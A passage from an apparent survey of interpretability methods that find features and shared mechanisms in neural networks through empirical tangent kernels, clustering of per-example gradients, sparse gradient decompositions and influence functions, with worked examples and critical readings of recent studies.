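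The second block appears with grokking, around the ninetieth pass through the data, and its alignment with the waves rises fastest near the start of the transition. Symmetry alone would not explain this block, because only 56 of the 840 possible non-constant waves in a and b depend on just their sum or just their difference.

Lin repeated the test on a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. A transformer learns a few frequencies that differ between training runs, so its features can't be known in advance. In the main run it learned two frequencies, which give four waves in a + b. For the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into scores, the top five eigenvectors overlapped with those waves by 3.97 out of a possible 4. The fifth eigenvector appears to be constant.

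In four further runs of the same length, the overlap followed how well the network had generalised:

| Accuracy on held-out sums | Overlap with waves in a + b | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.94 of 4 | 98% |
| 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 | 80% |
| 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 | 71% |
| 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 | 54% |

But the unembedding matrix is a linear last layer, so this kernel compares only activations. A principal component analysis of the activations, which finds the directions along which they vary most, would give the same eigenvectors if it didn't subtract the mean first, as it usually does. The transformer result supports the idea that eigenvectors can reveal features, but it doesn't show that gradients are needed to find them.

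### Why the kernel keeps changing after the training data is fitted

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, offer an explanation for the late growth of Fourier structure. They study networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero and so prevents a perfect fit. Their theorem covers networks whose output scales by a fixed power D when all the weights scale together. If the kernel stayed fixed, the fraction of the target left unlearned along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ would be

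Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is the strength of the decay. With Dλ = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 10 leaves 1% unlearned and an eigenvalue of 0.1 leaves half. In a finite network the remaining error also changes the kernel, and it can enlarge the eigenvalues of the patterns the task needs until the held-out answers come right.

The last step assumes that correcting the output along a useful pattern strengthens the kernel along that pattern. Pracher and colleagues adopt this assumption because it fits their observations. In their modular-addition network, Fourier structure kept growing in the kernel after training accuracy levelled off, and the delay before generalisation scaled with the learning rate and the decay as predicted.

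Pracher and colleagues cite two findings that count against relying on the eNTK to detect when a network acquires a new ability. Large changes in the eNTK can come before the changes in representation that track generalisation more closely, and some linear models also generalise late, although their kernel cannot change.

### Finding the top eigenvectors without the matrix

The kernel of a language model is far too large to store. Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google, assigns a score to each of 262,144 tokens. On 1,024 inputs, its flattened eNTK has about 268 million rows and 7 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill about 288 petabytes at four bytes each. One eigenvector would take about a gigabyte.

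The model computes all its scores as a linear function of 640 activations, so at most 1,024 × 640 = 655,360 of the full kernel's eigenvalues can differ from zero. A smaller matrix with that many rows has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors convert directly into those of the full kernel. Storing the smaller matrix would still take about 1.7 terabytes, but each of its eigenvectors takes up only 2.6 megabytes.

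Lanczos iteration finds the top eigenvectors without storing either matrix, because it only needs to multiply the kernel by a vector. If J is the matrix with one output gradient in each row, then K = JJᵀ, and the product Kv takes two steps:

1. Add up the gradients, weighting each by its entry in v. Ordinary backpropagation computes this sum without storing the separate gradients.
2. Compute how fast each output would change if the parameters moved along that sum. Forward-mode differentiation gives this directly.

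In the three-input example, multiplying (1, 1, 1) by the kernel gives (4, 4, 10), and multiplying again gives (28, 28, 76). The ratio of A's entry to D's is then 0.368, compared with 0.366 in the true top eigenvector. Repeated multiplication alone finds only the top eigenvector. Lanczos iteration also keeps the earlier vectors, makes them perpendicular to one another, and looks for the best approximate eigenvectors among their combinations. The starting vector should be random, because (1, 1, 1) is exactly perpendicular to the eigenvector that separates A from C, so multiplying it by the kernel never produces a component along that eigenvector.

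### Grammar in a small language model

Lin used this method to look for grammatical features in Gemma-3-270M. The inputs were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each of eight parts of speech had 128 passages in which both the actual next word and the model's predicted next word were that part of speech. A language tool also labelled the predicted words for properties such as tense and number, which brought the total to 14 features.

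For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of a layerwise kernel, using one weight matrix per layer. These eigenvectors give each passage 640 numbers, which Lin reduced to one by keeping the dominant pattern. The competing method used the top 25 principal components of the activations at each layer. For every feature, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best direction and the other half to score it.

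The eNTK had a higher AUROC than principal components on 13 of the 14 features. For nouns it scored 0.994 against 0.964, and for plurals 0.799 against 0.718. It scored lower only on third person, with 0.841 against 0.859. The advantage was mostly small but consistent across three fresh samples of passages, where the eNTK scored higher on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 features.

One eigenvector from layer 16 gives an example of such a group. Of the 20 passages with the highest values, 15 end in "to", as in "Max started to", and the rest end in "didn't", "didn't even" or "can". After all of these endings, the next word is likely to be the base form of a verb. The group therefore seems to reflect what the model has to predict more than the last word it has read. But searching for a simple list of such endings would find much the same passages, so the example doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

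Some of the eNTK's advantage over principal components may come simply from its use of the model's output. The labels describe the word the model is about to predict, and the eNTK consists of derivatives of the model's predictions, whereas principal components are computed without regard to how activations affect the output. Principal components of the output scores would have been a useful check. Lin also did not compare the eNTK with a sparse autoencoder, on the grounds that about 65,000 tokens are too few to train one. Working on little data is a point in the eNTK's favour, but an autoencoder already trained on a large collection of text would be a stronger baseline. The passages are also very simple, and their selection makes part of speech a prominent difference between them.

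All of this evidence is correlational, as Lin acknowledges. None of these experiments changed the model along an eigenvector's direction to see whether the model's grammar changed. Without such a test, an eigenvector that picks out past-tense verbs doesn't show that any weights perform one function on all those passages.

### How well the kernel describes a trained network

If the eNTK captured most of what a trained network does, its eigenvectors would be a more natural place to look for features. The usual test is to put the trained kernel into the regression formula and compare its predictions with the network's. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta did this for a network that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The average error was 2.11 K for the network, 2.24 K for the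 trained kernel and 21.7 K for the kernel from before training. The kernel from before training is a weak baseline, because that temperature averaged about 17.5 K and predicting 0 K for every material would apparently have given a smaller error.

The trained kernel's success is also less surprising when the network's last layer is linear, because the output is then a weighted sum of the final activations, which are entries in the gradient. The trained network is therefore a linear function of its own gradient, so kernel regression can in principle recover it, whether or not the individual eigenvectors are meaningful.

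Other results are mixed. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report that a trained network's kernel often predicts at least as well as the network. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) found that the initial kernel was a poor substitute for the network in a particle-physics problem. A few rounds of training improved the kernel, but even the fully trained kernel captured only part of the network's behaviour. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) attributes the part that no such kernel can capture to the network's nonlinearity, which depends on the network's width and on how close the network stays to the fixed-kernel regime.

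Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested the original theorem in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* and concluded that it does not hold well in practice. Adding a layer to a network did not change its error as the matching change to the kernel predicted. A kernel that does not account for training also did about as well as the neural tangent kernel. These results are a problem for the infinite-width theory, but they give little evidence about kernels computed from trained weights.

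Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, may fit the theory better because the weights move less. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel during fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its starting value. However, large eigenvalues dominate this measure. If the top eigenvalue were ten times the second and the rest were negligible, the cosine would stay at 0.99 even if the second eigenvector changed completely. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that ordinary fine-tuning does not always behave linearly. They add a penalty for moving away from the original weights and prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

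The map of materials produced in the superconductor study is a better reason to take the eigenvectors seriously. Kaplan and colleagues centred the kernel and used its top two eigenvectors as coordinates for 16,414 materials, which preserved 92% of the variance. They divided the map into eight clusters, several of which matched known families of superconductors, although the network had seen only each material's chemical composition and transition temperature. CeCoIn₅ was also fairly close to YbRh₂Si₂ in gradient distance. The two compounds share no elements, but in both the electrons behave as if they were unusually heavy.

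The boundaries between the clusters are blurred. A silhouette score compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, and a score of 1 means perfect separation. The average scores for the eight clusters ranged from 0.14 to 0.45. The clusters with higher scores tended to be the recognisable families, while some of the others had no obvious chemical theme.

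## Clustering per-example gradients

Clustering puts each input in exactly one group, which is easier to read than a kernel's many eigenvectors, each of which places every input on a scale. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used clustering to look for the separate skills of a language model. They conjectured that a model learns indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and that it has either learned a piece or not. They call these pieces quanta. If a model uses the same quantum for two predictions, both loss gradients should be non-zero and similar for the parameters that implement it. Clusters of similar gradients might therefore reveal the quanta.

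### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

The method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), has five steps:

1. Choose a set of tokens, each with the text that comes before it.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each token.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that the inner product of two gradients is their cosine.
4. Turn each cosine c into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
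5. Apply spectral clustering to the table of similarities. This takes the leading eigenvectors of a normalised version of the table, uses each token's entries in them as its coordinates, and groups nearby tokens with k-means.

K-means starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In the small network from the earlier sections, the cosine of 0.58 between A and D becomes an angular similarity of 0.70, and the cosine of 0 between A and C becomes 0.5, so unrelated tokens get half the maximum score. This does little harm, because a baseline similarity shared by all pairs mostly ends up in a single eigenvector.

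In 2023, Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They used only tokens to which the model had given a probability above about 90%, because they were looking for the mechanisms behind correct predictions. They left out the gradients for the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalisation layers. Even so, 10,000 gradients of 19 million numbers fill about 760 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the method would need far more computing resources on a large model.

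The number of clusters was set to 400, so each contained 25 tokens on average. Many, but not all, of the clusters were coherent. In one, every token was the next item in a number sequence, although the numbers varied. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained instances of "time" following "Once upon a". Another contained tokens from nouns that the story had already mentioned, such as the end of "sunflower".

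### Clusters that share a next token

In most clusters, every example had the same output token. Michaud and colleagues inspected these clusters and judged that the examples usually had more in common than that token. For example, a cluster of commas might contain only commas that follow an opening phrase such as "A few moments later".

However, the loss gradient is already biased towards such clusters because it contains the residual, which depends on the actual next token. A short calculation shows that two residuals have a cosine of at least 0.5 if the next token is the same and at most 0.5 if it is different. This affects gradient similarity less directly in a deep network than in a one-layer classifier, but pairs with the same next token probably still tend to have more similar gradients. Grouping the tokens by next token alone would be a useful baseline for measuring how much the gradients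 add.

Michaud and colleagues also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying, where the same three-token sequence had appeared earlier in the text. They did so because such tokens are very common and because QDG had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. This failure seems important, because a method that groups predictions by mechanism should easily find copying. Copying is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, and it works the same way for many different tokens.

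### The number and size of the clusters

The number of clusters, 400, does not follow from the theory. There may be no correct number, because skills can be nested. For example, continuing a number sequence could be one skill, or separate skills for dates, list numbers and page numbers.

The theory predicts how cluster sizes should vary. Suppose predictions require the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and larger models learn more skills in order of frequency. After a model has learned the first n skills, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to n^−α. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the reducible part of the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −α. For the Pythia models, α was about 0.083, so a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

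Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24. They didn't know how many clusters to use, so they drew the curves for many different numbers of clusters and took the slope of the outer edge that the curves form together. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction, but also with many other predictions.

A test with known skills gives more reason for doubt. A small network was trained on 500 subtasks, each of which asks whether three particular bits in a list of 100 contain an odd number of ones. On average, inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients than inputs from different subtasks. But the true slope was −1.4, and QDG gave about −1.1. If QDG also flattened the slope for the language model, the true slope would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

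### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

QDG puts each token in one cluster, which makes sense only if the model uses one skill to predict it. Michaud and colleagues call tokens that depend on one skill monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and those that depend on several skills polygenic. They say it is probably unrealistic to assume that all the tokens are monogenic.

Their evidence comes from following the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, as it would if the larger model had learned the one skill needed to predict that token. More often, the loss improved at several sizes. They had only one training run per size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise. The gradual curves could mean either that most tokens depend on several discrete skills or that the model's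 knowledge does not come in discrete pieces.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied variants of QDG to the same small Pythia model. They clustered tokens by gradients, activations or both, and obtained thousands of clusters. For each cluster, they estimated how much setting each sparse autoencoder feature to zero would change the loss. The features with large effects, and the connections between them, form a circuit for that cluster.

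The circuits showed that two of the clusters each combined several mechanisms, although each had at first seemed to have only one. In the cluster where the next token was "to", one feature promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another promoted it after the object of a verb or preposition. In the other cluster, the model continued sequences, for example predicting 4 after a text that contains "A3" and then another "A". It used general features for finding the next item, along with narrow features that recognise the repeated "A" and copy information from the 3.

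Both clusters are coherent, but neither has a single mechanism behind it. A finer clustering might separate the two uses of "to", but it wouldn't help with the sequences, because the copying and successor features work together on the same token. It is unclear how typical these examples are, since Marks and colleagues chose them from a very large set and describe evaluating the clusters as an important open problem.

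### Separating skills by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, designed POLCA, a method for polygenic tokens. It splits the loss on each token into parts and clusters the parts separately, so one token can belong to several groups.

Training moves the parameters a little at each step. If b is a direction in parameter space, written as a list of length 1, then the movement along b changes the loss on input x by about

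(g(x)·b) × (Δθ·b)

where g(x) is the loss gradient and Δθ is the change in the parameters. The first factor is how steeply the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far training moved in that direction. POLCA adds a correction for curvature and sums these changes over training, which gives a separate loss curve for every token and direction. For directions, it uses those in which the average loss curves most sharply at various points in training. These are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two tokens then belong together in a direction if their curves in that direction have similar shapes.

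Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer requires adding a column, and sometimes also carrying a 1 from the column before. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, which the model learns at different times, but not the carries. The purest clusters that each method found were:

| What the method clusters | Highest share of carries in any cluster |
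|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51.4% |
| Change in that loss | 52.4% |
| Loss change due to individual weights | 79.2% |
| Loss change along Hessian directions (POLCA) | 97.3% |

With random digits, a carry is needed about half the time, so the first two results are close to chance. The comparison slightly favors POLCA, because it forms clusters in many directions and the table reports only the best one. But the carry cluster in the second direction alone was 90% pure.

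POLCA clusters the curves with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance and can leave outliers unclustered. Before clustering, POLCA also removes the tokens whose loss rises along a direction. In the addition task, this removed almost half of the tokens on average.

On English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. In one direction, a cluster of noun phrases that restate the noun before them moved in the opposite way to a cluster of similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list.

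These groups describe how the model learned, so two skills learned together could still have separate mechanisms in the finished network. POLCA also needs many saved checkpoints and Hessian eigenvectors, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to models with up to 40 million parameters.

### Random projection

For a model with eight billion parameters, 10,000 gradients would fill about 320 terabytes. Random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of k numbers. To compute each number, we multiply every entry of the gradient by +1 or −1, chosen at random, then add up the results and divide by √k. We draw a new set of signs for each of the k numbers and reuse the same k sets for every gradient.

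This works because, in the inner product of two short lists, the products of matching entries add up to the true inner product, and the products of different entries cancel on average because their signs are random. With k = 8,192, the 10,000 gradients take up about 330 megabytes.

The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) states it as follows: N points can be mapped to k dimensions with every squared distance changing by at most a fraction ε, as long as k is at least a constant times log(N)/ε². The required k depends on the number of inputs, not the number of parameters. Inner products don't always keep the same relative precision, though the paper claims they do. Two perpendicular gradients have an inner product of exactly 0, but the inner product of their projections is almost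 never exactly 0.

For gradients of length 1, the typical error in the cosine is about 1/√k, or 0.011 for k = 8,192. That is small enough to distinguish cosines of 0.1 and 0.5, but not 0.01 and 0.02. Clusters that depend on many very small similarities may therefore be lost.

For the eight-billion-parameter model, there would be about 66 trillion signs. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid this by compressing the gradient of each weight matrix separately, multiplying it on the left and right by small random matrices. This keeps the contributions of different weight matrices separate, but the projection mixes the entries within each matrix, so we can see that two inputs are similar but not which neurons are responsible.

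The lemma covers only ordinary distances. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that scores that also use the loss's curvature need separate conditions on k.

### Clustering training data

Much of the recent work on gradient clustering aims to improve training. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) observe that a model given many attempts at a maths problem often repeats the same approach. They sort the training solutions into groups, train a separate model on each group (or one model with a different label for each group), and then divide the attempts equally among the groups.

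One experiment tested whether gradients can find the groups by mixing solutions written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Gradients were computed on a third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then projected with random signs and clustered. The clusters matched the models that wrote the solutions with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of each model's solutions that are found. Training with these clusters worked almost as well as training with the true labels. On a maths dataset without known groups, training with gradient clusters improved results by up to 10% over ordinary training.

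The 98.7% result shows that gradients carry information about who wrote a solution. But the two authors have distinct styles, so a classifier that reads only the text might do as well. The model whose gradients were clustered also wrote none of the solutions, so the groups don't show that it has two ways of solving problems.

The improvement in training is also weak evidence about mechanisms. Suppose the models trained on two groups solve a given problem with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If each model makes half of the k attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

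1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.1 and two attempts, this probability is 55%. A single model that picks one of the two approaches at random each time would succeed 51% of the time. The advantage exists whenever p₁ and p₂ differ, whatever the reason. Wu and colleagues found that even random groups sometimes helped on a number puzzle, though no more than groups based on the search strategy in each solution.

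In *GRADIENTSPACE*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) cluster training data because examples whose gradients conflict can interfere with each other's learning. They first compared gradients with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 500 pairs of sentences of varying similarity, they computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and of the two adapter gradients in Llama-2-7B. The embedding similarity did not predict the gradient similarity. This fits the idea that a model can process similar texts differently, but noise in the loss gradients could produce the same result. Measuring how well gradient similarity agrees between two versions of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

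The GradientSpace method trains one adapter per cluster and a small router that chooses an adapter for each new input. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best silhouette score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, five clusters had the best score and also gave the highest accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose the number of clusters for training, but a different dataset could give a different number for the same model.

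The table shows accuracy with Llama-2-7B on a mixture of finance, stories, code and maths, and on two maths datasets. ELREA is an earlier method that clusters gradients after random projection.

| How the training data was divided | Mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 48.1% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| At random | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| By text embedding | 53.3% | 53.1% | 32.9% |
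| By projected gradient (ELREA) | 56.2% | 52.4% | 41.8% |
| By full gradient (GradientSpace) | 59.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

The random groups did worse than no division, so the choice of groups matters here. Gradient clusters beat embedding clusters by a wide margin on MATH but by only 1.6 points on GSM8K. Sridharan and colleagues attribute ELREA's lower accuracy to information lost in the projection. But ELREA also combines the answers of several adapters, while GradientSpace picks one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

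A simple router that compared each input's embedding with the average embedding of each gradient-based cluster chose the right cluster 95.1% of the time. This complicates the claim that embeddings miss what gradients capture, since embeddings were nearly enough to tell the clusters apart. Clustering by embedding would not necessarily have produced the same groups, however.

A more basic difference from these studies is that QDG uses tokens the model already predicts well, so its gradients give some information about the model's existing mechanisms. A gradient on new training text mostly describes how the model would have to change. Two examples can require the same change even if the model currently processes them differently, and good training results depend on that change.

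### Sparse parts instead of clusters

If most inputs depend on several skills, it makes sense to write each gradient as a sum of a few parts rather than assign it to a single cluster. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) does this by applying the technique behind sparse autoencoders to gradients instead of activations. Other researchers decompose the parameters, or cluster inputs by how individual components respond.

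Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, training only adapters with 2.2 million parameters. The method rescales each example's gradient so that directions of high curvature don't dominate, and reduces it to 6,800 numbers. It then learns 500 directions, called atoms, so that each gradient is approximately a sum of a few atoms. A typical atom was active on about 100 examples, which suggests roughly ten atoms per example.

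Rosser scored each atom by the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its 20 most strongly associated examples. Only five atoms scored above 0.5: short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser considers most of the remaining 457 to be noise or overly broad mixtures. The good atoms correspond to kinds of task rather than subjects such as science or history.

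The method still requires a choice of scale, set by the number of atoms and a penalty that controls how many of them each example can use. With a tenth of the chosen penalty, a typical atom covered about 2,500 examples, and with ten times the penalty, no atom was active on any example. Grammar correction appeared as three atoms and code generation as five, which fits the suspicion that skills are nested and that there is no single correct number of them.

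Rosser also changed the model's weights along five of the atoms and measured the effect on its responses, a kind of test that the eNTK studies lacked:

| Atom | Average cosine | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
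| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is hard to explain as an accident. The decreases are less convincing, because a large enough change in any direction can damage a model. The model became incoherent at the strongest settings for yes/no answers. Random changes of the same size would be a useful control. The atom with the highest average cosine was also far from the easiest to strengthen, so similar gradients are not a reliable sign that a direction controls a behaviour.

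The bulleted-list experiment shows that one direction in the weights can control the use of bulleted lists across many prompts, but even this result doesn't establish that the unmodified model uses the same components each time it writes a list. The atom comes from gradients of examples with bulleted lists, and moving the weights along such gradients makes those responses more likely by design.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, return to the original idea of discrete skills but allow several per prediction. They trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. At many checkpoints, they took the inner product of the gradient for one prediction with the gradient for the whole training set, which estimates how much training was helping that prediction at the time. They then approximated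 these values as sums of units. Each unit has a list of the predictions it applies to and a curve that shows when the model learned it.

They stopped adding units when the next one explained less than 3% of the variation in its layer, which gave 13 units. A finer analysis gave 22. They built a simpler replacement model from the 13 units, and it chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Five units are active when the model predicts "forty" in 346, so even this small task seems to be polygenic.

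When Minniti and colleagues removed or replaced messages between units, the replacement model's performance fell substantially. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet show the transformer has matching mechanisms. They also haven't tried the method on natural language or checked whether the same units appear in repeated training runs.

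## Influence functions as a measure of shared processing

An influence function is a tool from statistics that estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Gradient similarity becomes an influence function when the gradients are rescaled by curvature, as Rosser did before looking for atoms. Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* to trace the predictions of neural networks back to their training data. The formula is symmetric, so it also gives a similarity score for any two inputs, even if the model trained on neither.

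### Upweighting one training example

Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise it, so that the gradient of R is 0. If we give one example z some extra weight ε, the quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The minimum shifts by a small amount Δ, and the gradient at the new minimum is again 0:

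∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, the first term is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R. The second is about εg, where g is the loss gradient on z. Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The loss on another example z′, with gradient g′, then changes by about −ε g′ᵀH⁻¹g. Setting ε to −1/n estimates the effect of removing z from the training data, without retraining the model. To compare two inputs, we can drop the factor −ε and use

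s(z, z′) = gᵀH⁻¹g′

A positive score means extra weight on either example would lower the loss on the other. Without H⁻¹, the score is the inner product of the two gradients.

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as a measure of resistance from the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many of those examples, the curvature in that direction is high, so extra weight on z moves the parameters only slightly in that direction.

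### How curvature changes the groups

A model with two parameters might have gradients g = (3, 1) and g′ = (3, −1) on two inputs. Their inner product is 9 − 1 = 8 and both have length √10, so their cosine is 0.8. If the curvature is 9 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, then H = diag(9, 1), and extra weight on the first input moves the parameters in proportion to (3/9, 1/1), or (1/3, 1). The effect on the second input is 3 × 1/3 = 1 through the first parameter and −1 × 1 = −1 through the second, so the influence score is 0.

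We get the same result by dividing each entry of a gradient by the square root of its curvature. The gradients become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

High curvature often means that many inputs have large gradients in a direction. For a language model's usual loss, the standard approximation to the Hessian is an average of products of gradient entries, computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. A curvature of 9 therefore corresponds to a typical gradient entry of about 3. Both inputs in the example have an entry of 3 for the first parameter, which is little evidence that they are more similar to each other than to other inputs. Such a direction can dominate the plain cosine of nearly every pair. After the correction, it counts as one direction among many, and the groups depend more on directions that distinguish some inputs from others.

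Koh and Liang saw this effect in a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 therefore appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. Many of the 7s turned out to be harmful once the inverse Hessian was included.

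The correction also makes the score independent of the scale in which each weight is stored. If a weight is stored at a tenth of its value and multiplied by ten when used, each of the two gradients with respect to it grows tenfold and its curvature grows a hundredfold, so the changes cancel.

Influence functions should group inputs differently from the eNTK's top eigenvectors. Lin points out in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that the two are not directly related, because the inverse Hessian suppresses the leading gradient directions.

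### Making it usable

The derivation assumes a single minimum and positive curvature in every direction. Large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat, and people usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so some curvatures can be negative. A common remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in the parameters and has no negative curvature. Damping then adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that nearly flat directions don't get very large weights.

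Without damping, the correction can remove the groups altogether. Suppose we estimate the curvature from the gradients of the same inputs that we want to group, and there are more parameters than inputs. Unless some gradients are combinations of others, the score of any two different inputs is then exactly 0. With damping, a pattern whose eigenvalue in the plain kernel (divided by the number of inputs) is Λ gets a weight proportional to Λ/(Λ + λ). Patterns far above λ count about equally, and those far below it keep roughly their original proportions. In the two-parameter example, the choice of λ takes the cosine from 0 back to 0.8:

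| Damping λ | Cosine of the weighted gradients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| Very large | 0.80 |

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) set λ to a tenth of each layer's average curvature, which would be 0.5 here. Damping also removes the protection against rescaled weights, because it adds the same λ regardless of the weight's units.

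The next obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the matrix has 16 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) assumes that the two factors in a weight's gradient, the incoming activation and the receiving neuron's effect on the loss, vary independently. This lets it store one matrix for the activations and one for the effects, with 17 million entries in total. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one.

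Both versions ignore interactions between layers, so when all inputs share a direction that spans several layers, they correct for it only one layer at a time. The benefit is that the influence splits into a contribution from each layer. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention weights, which is a drawback for finding shared mechanisms because attention heads do much of the copying.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian. It adds up the plain inner products at checkpoints saved during training, each multiplied by the learning rate η at that point:

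Σ_t η_t g_t(z)·g_t(z′)

This doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, but it omits the curvature correction, so a direction shared by all examples can dominate again. The sum also covers all of training, so two inputs that shared a mechanism early on can keep a high score even if the finished network processes them separately.

TRAK, from Park and colleagues (2023), treats the network as a linear model of its gradients and shortens each gradient by random projection. It uses the gradient of the correct answer's log-odds, not of the loss. If φ(z) is the projected gradient and Φ has one such gradient per row for all the training examples, the score is

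φ(z′)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for z. The matrix in the middle plays the role of the curvature. The last factor matters for the effect of training on z, but we could drop it when grouping inputs, so that confident predictions aren't penalised.

TRAK uses a linear approximation of the network, and its projection of the gradients hides which weights two inputs share. It usually also averages over several separately trained models. The averaging makes attribution more reliable, but the resulting groups reflect what such models tend to do rather than the mechanisms of any one model.

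### Evidence that influence reflects mechanisms

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish, using a picture of a clownfish that both classified correctly. One compared pixels directly, and training images far from the test picture in pixel space had almost no influence on its prediction. The other was a large image network with only its top layer retrained, and pixel distance mattered much less. The two training images that most helped this network shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, and some pictures of dogs also helped. Influence thus distinguished two ways of reaching the same answer, as Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps did for horses.

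In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For a range of prompts and answers, they searched millions of training passages for those that most raised the probability of the answer. The connection between these passages and the prompt became more abstract as the models grew. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, the smallest model's top passages included a legal argument about the clips on a lift, while the largest model's included worked solutions to mathematical problems. For code that performed a binary search with meaningless variable names, the largest model's top passages included a binary search in another programming language.

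These examples are hand-picked, and simple factual prompts showed a smaller difference. A test with translated prompts gives better evidence for shared mechanisms because it removes most of the overlap in wording. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two English prompts, then measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the prompts. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size.

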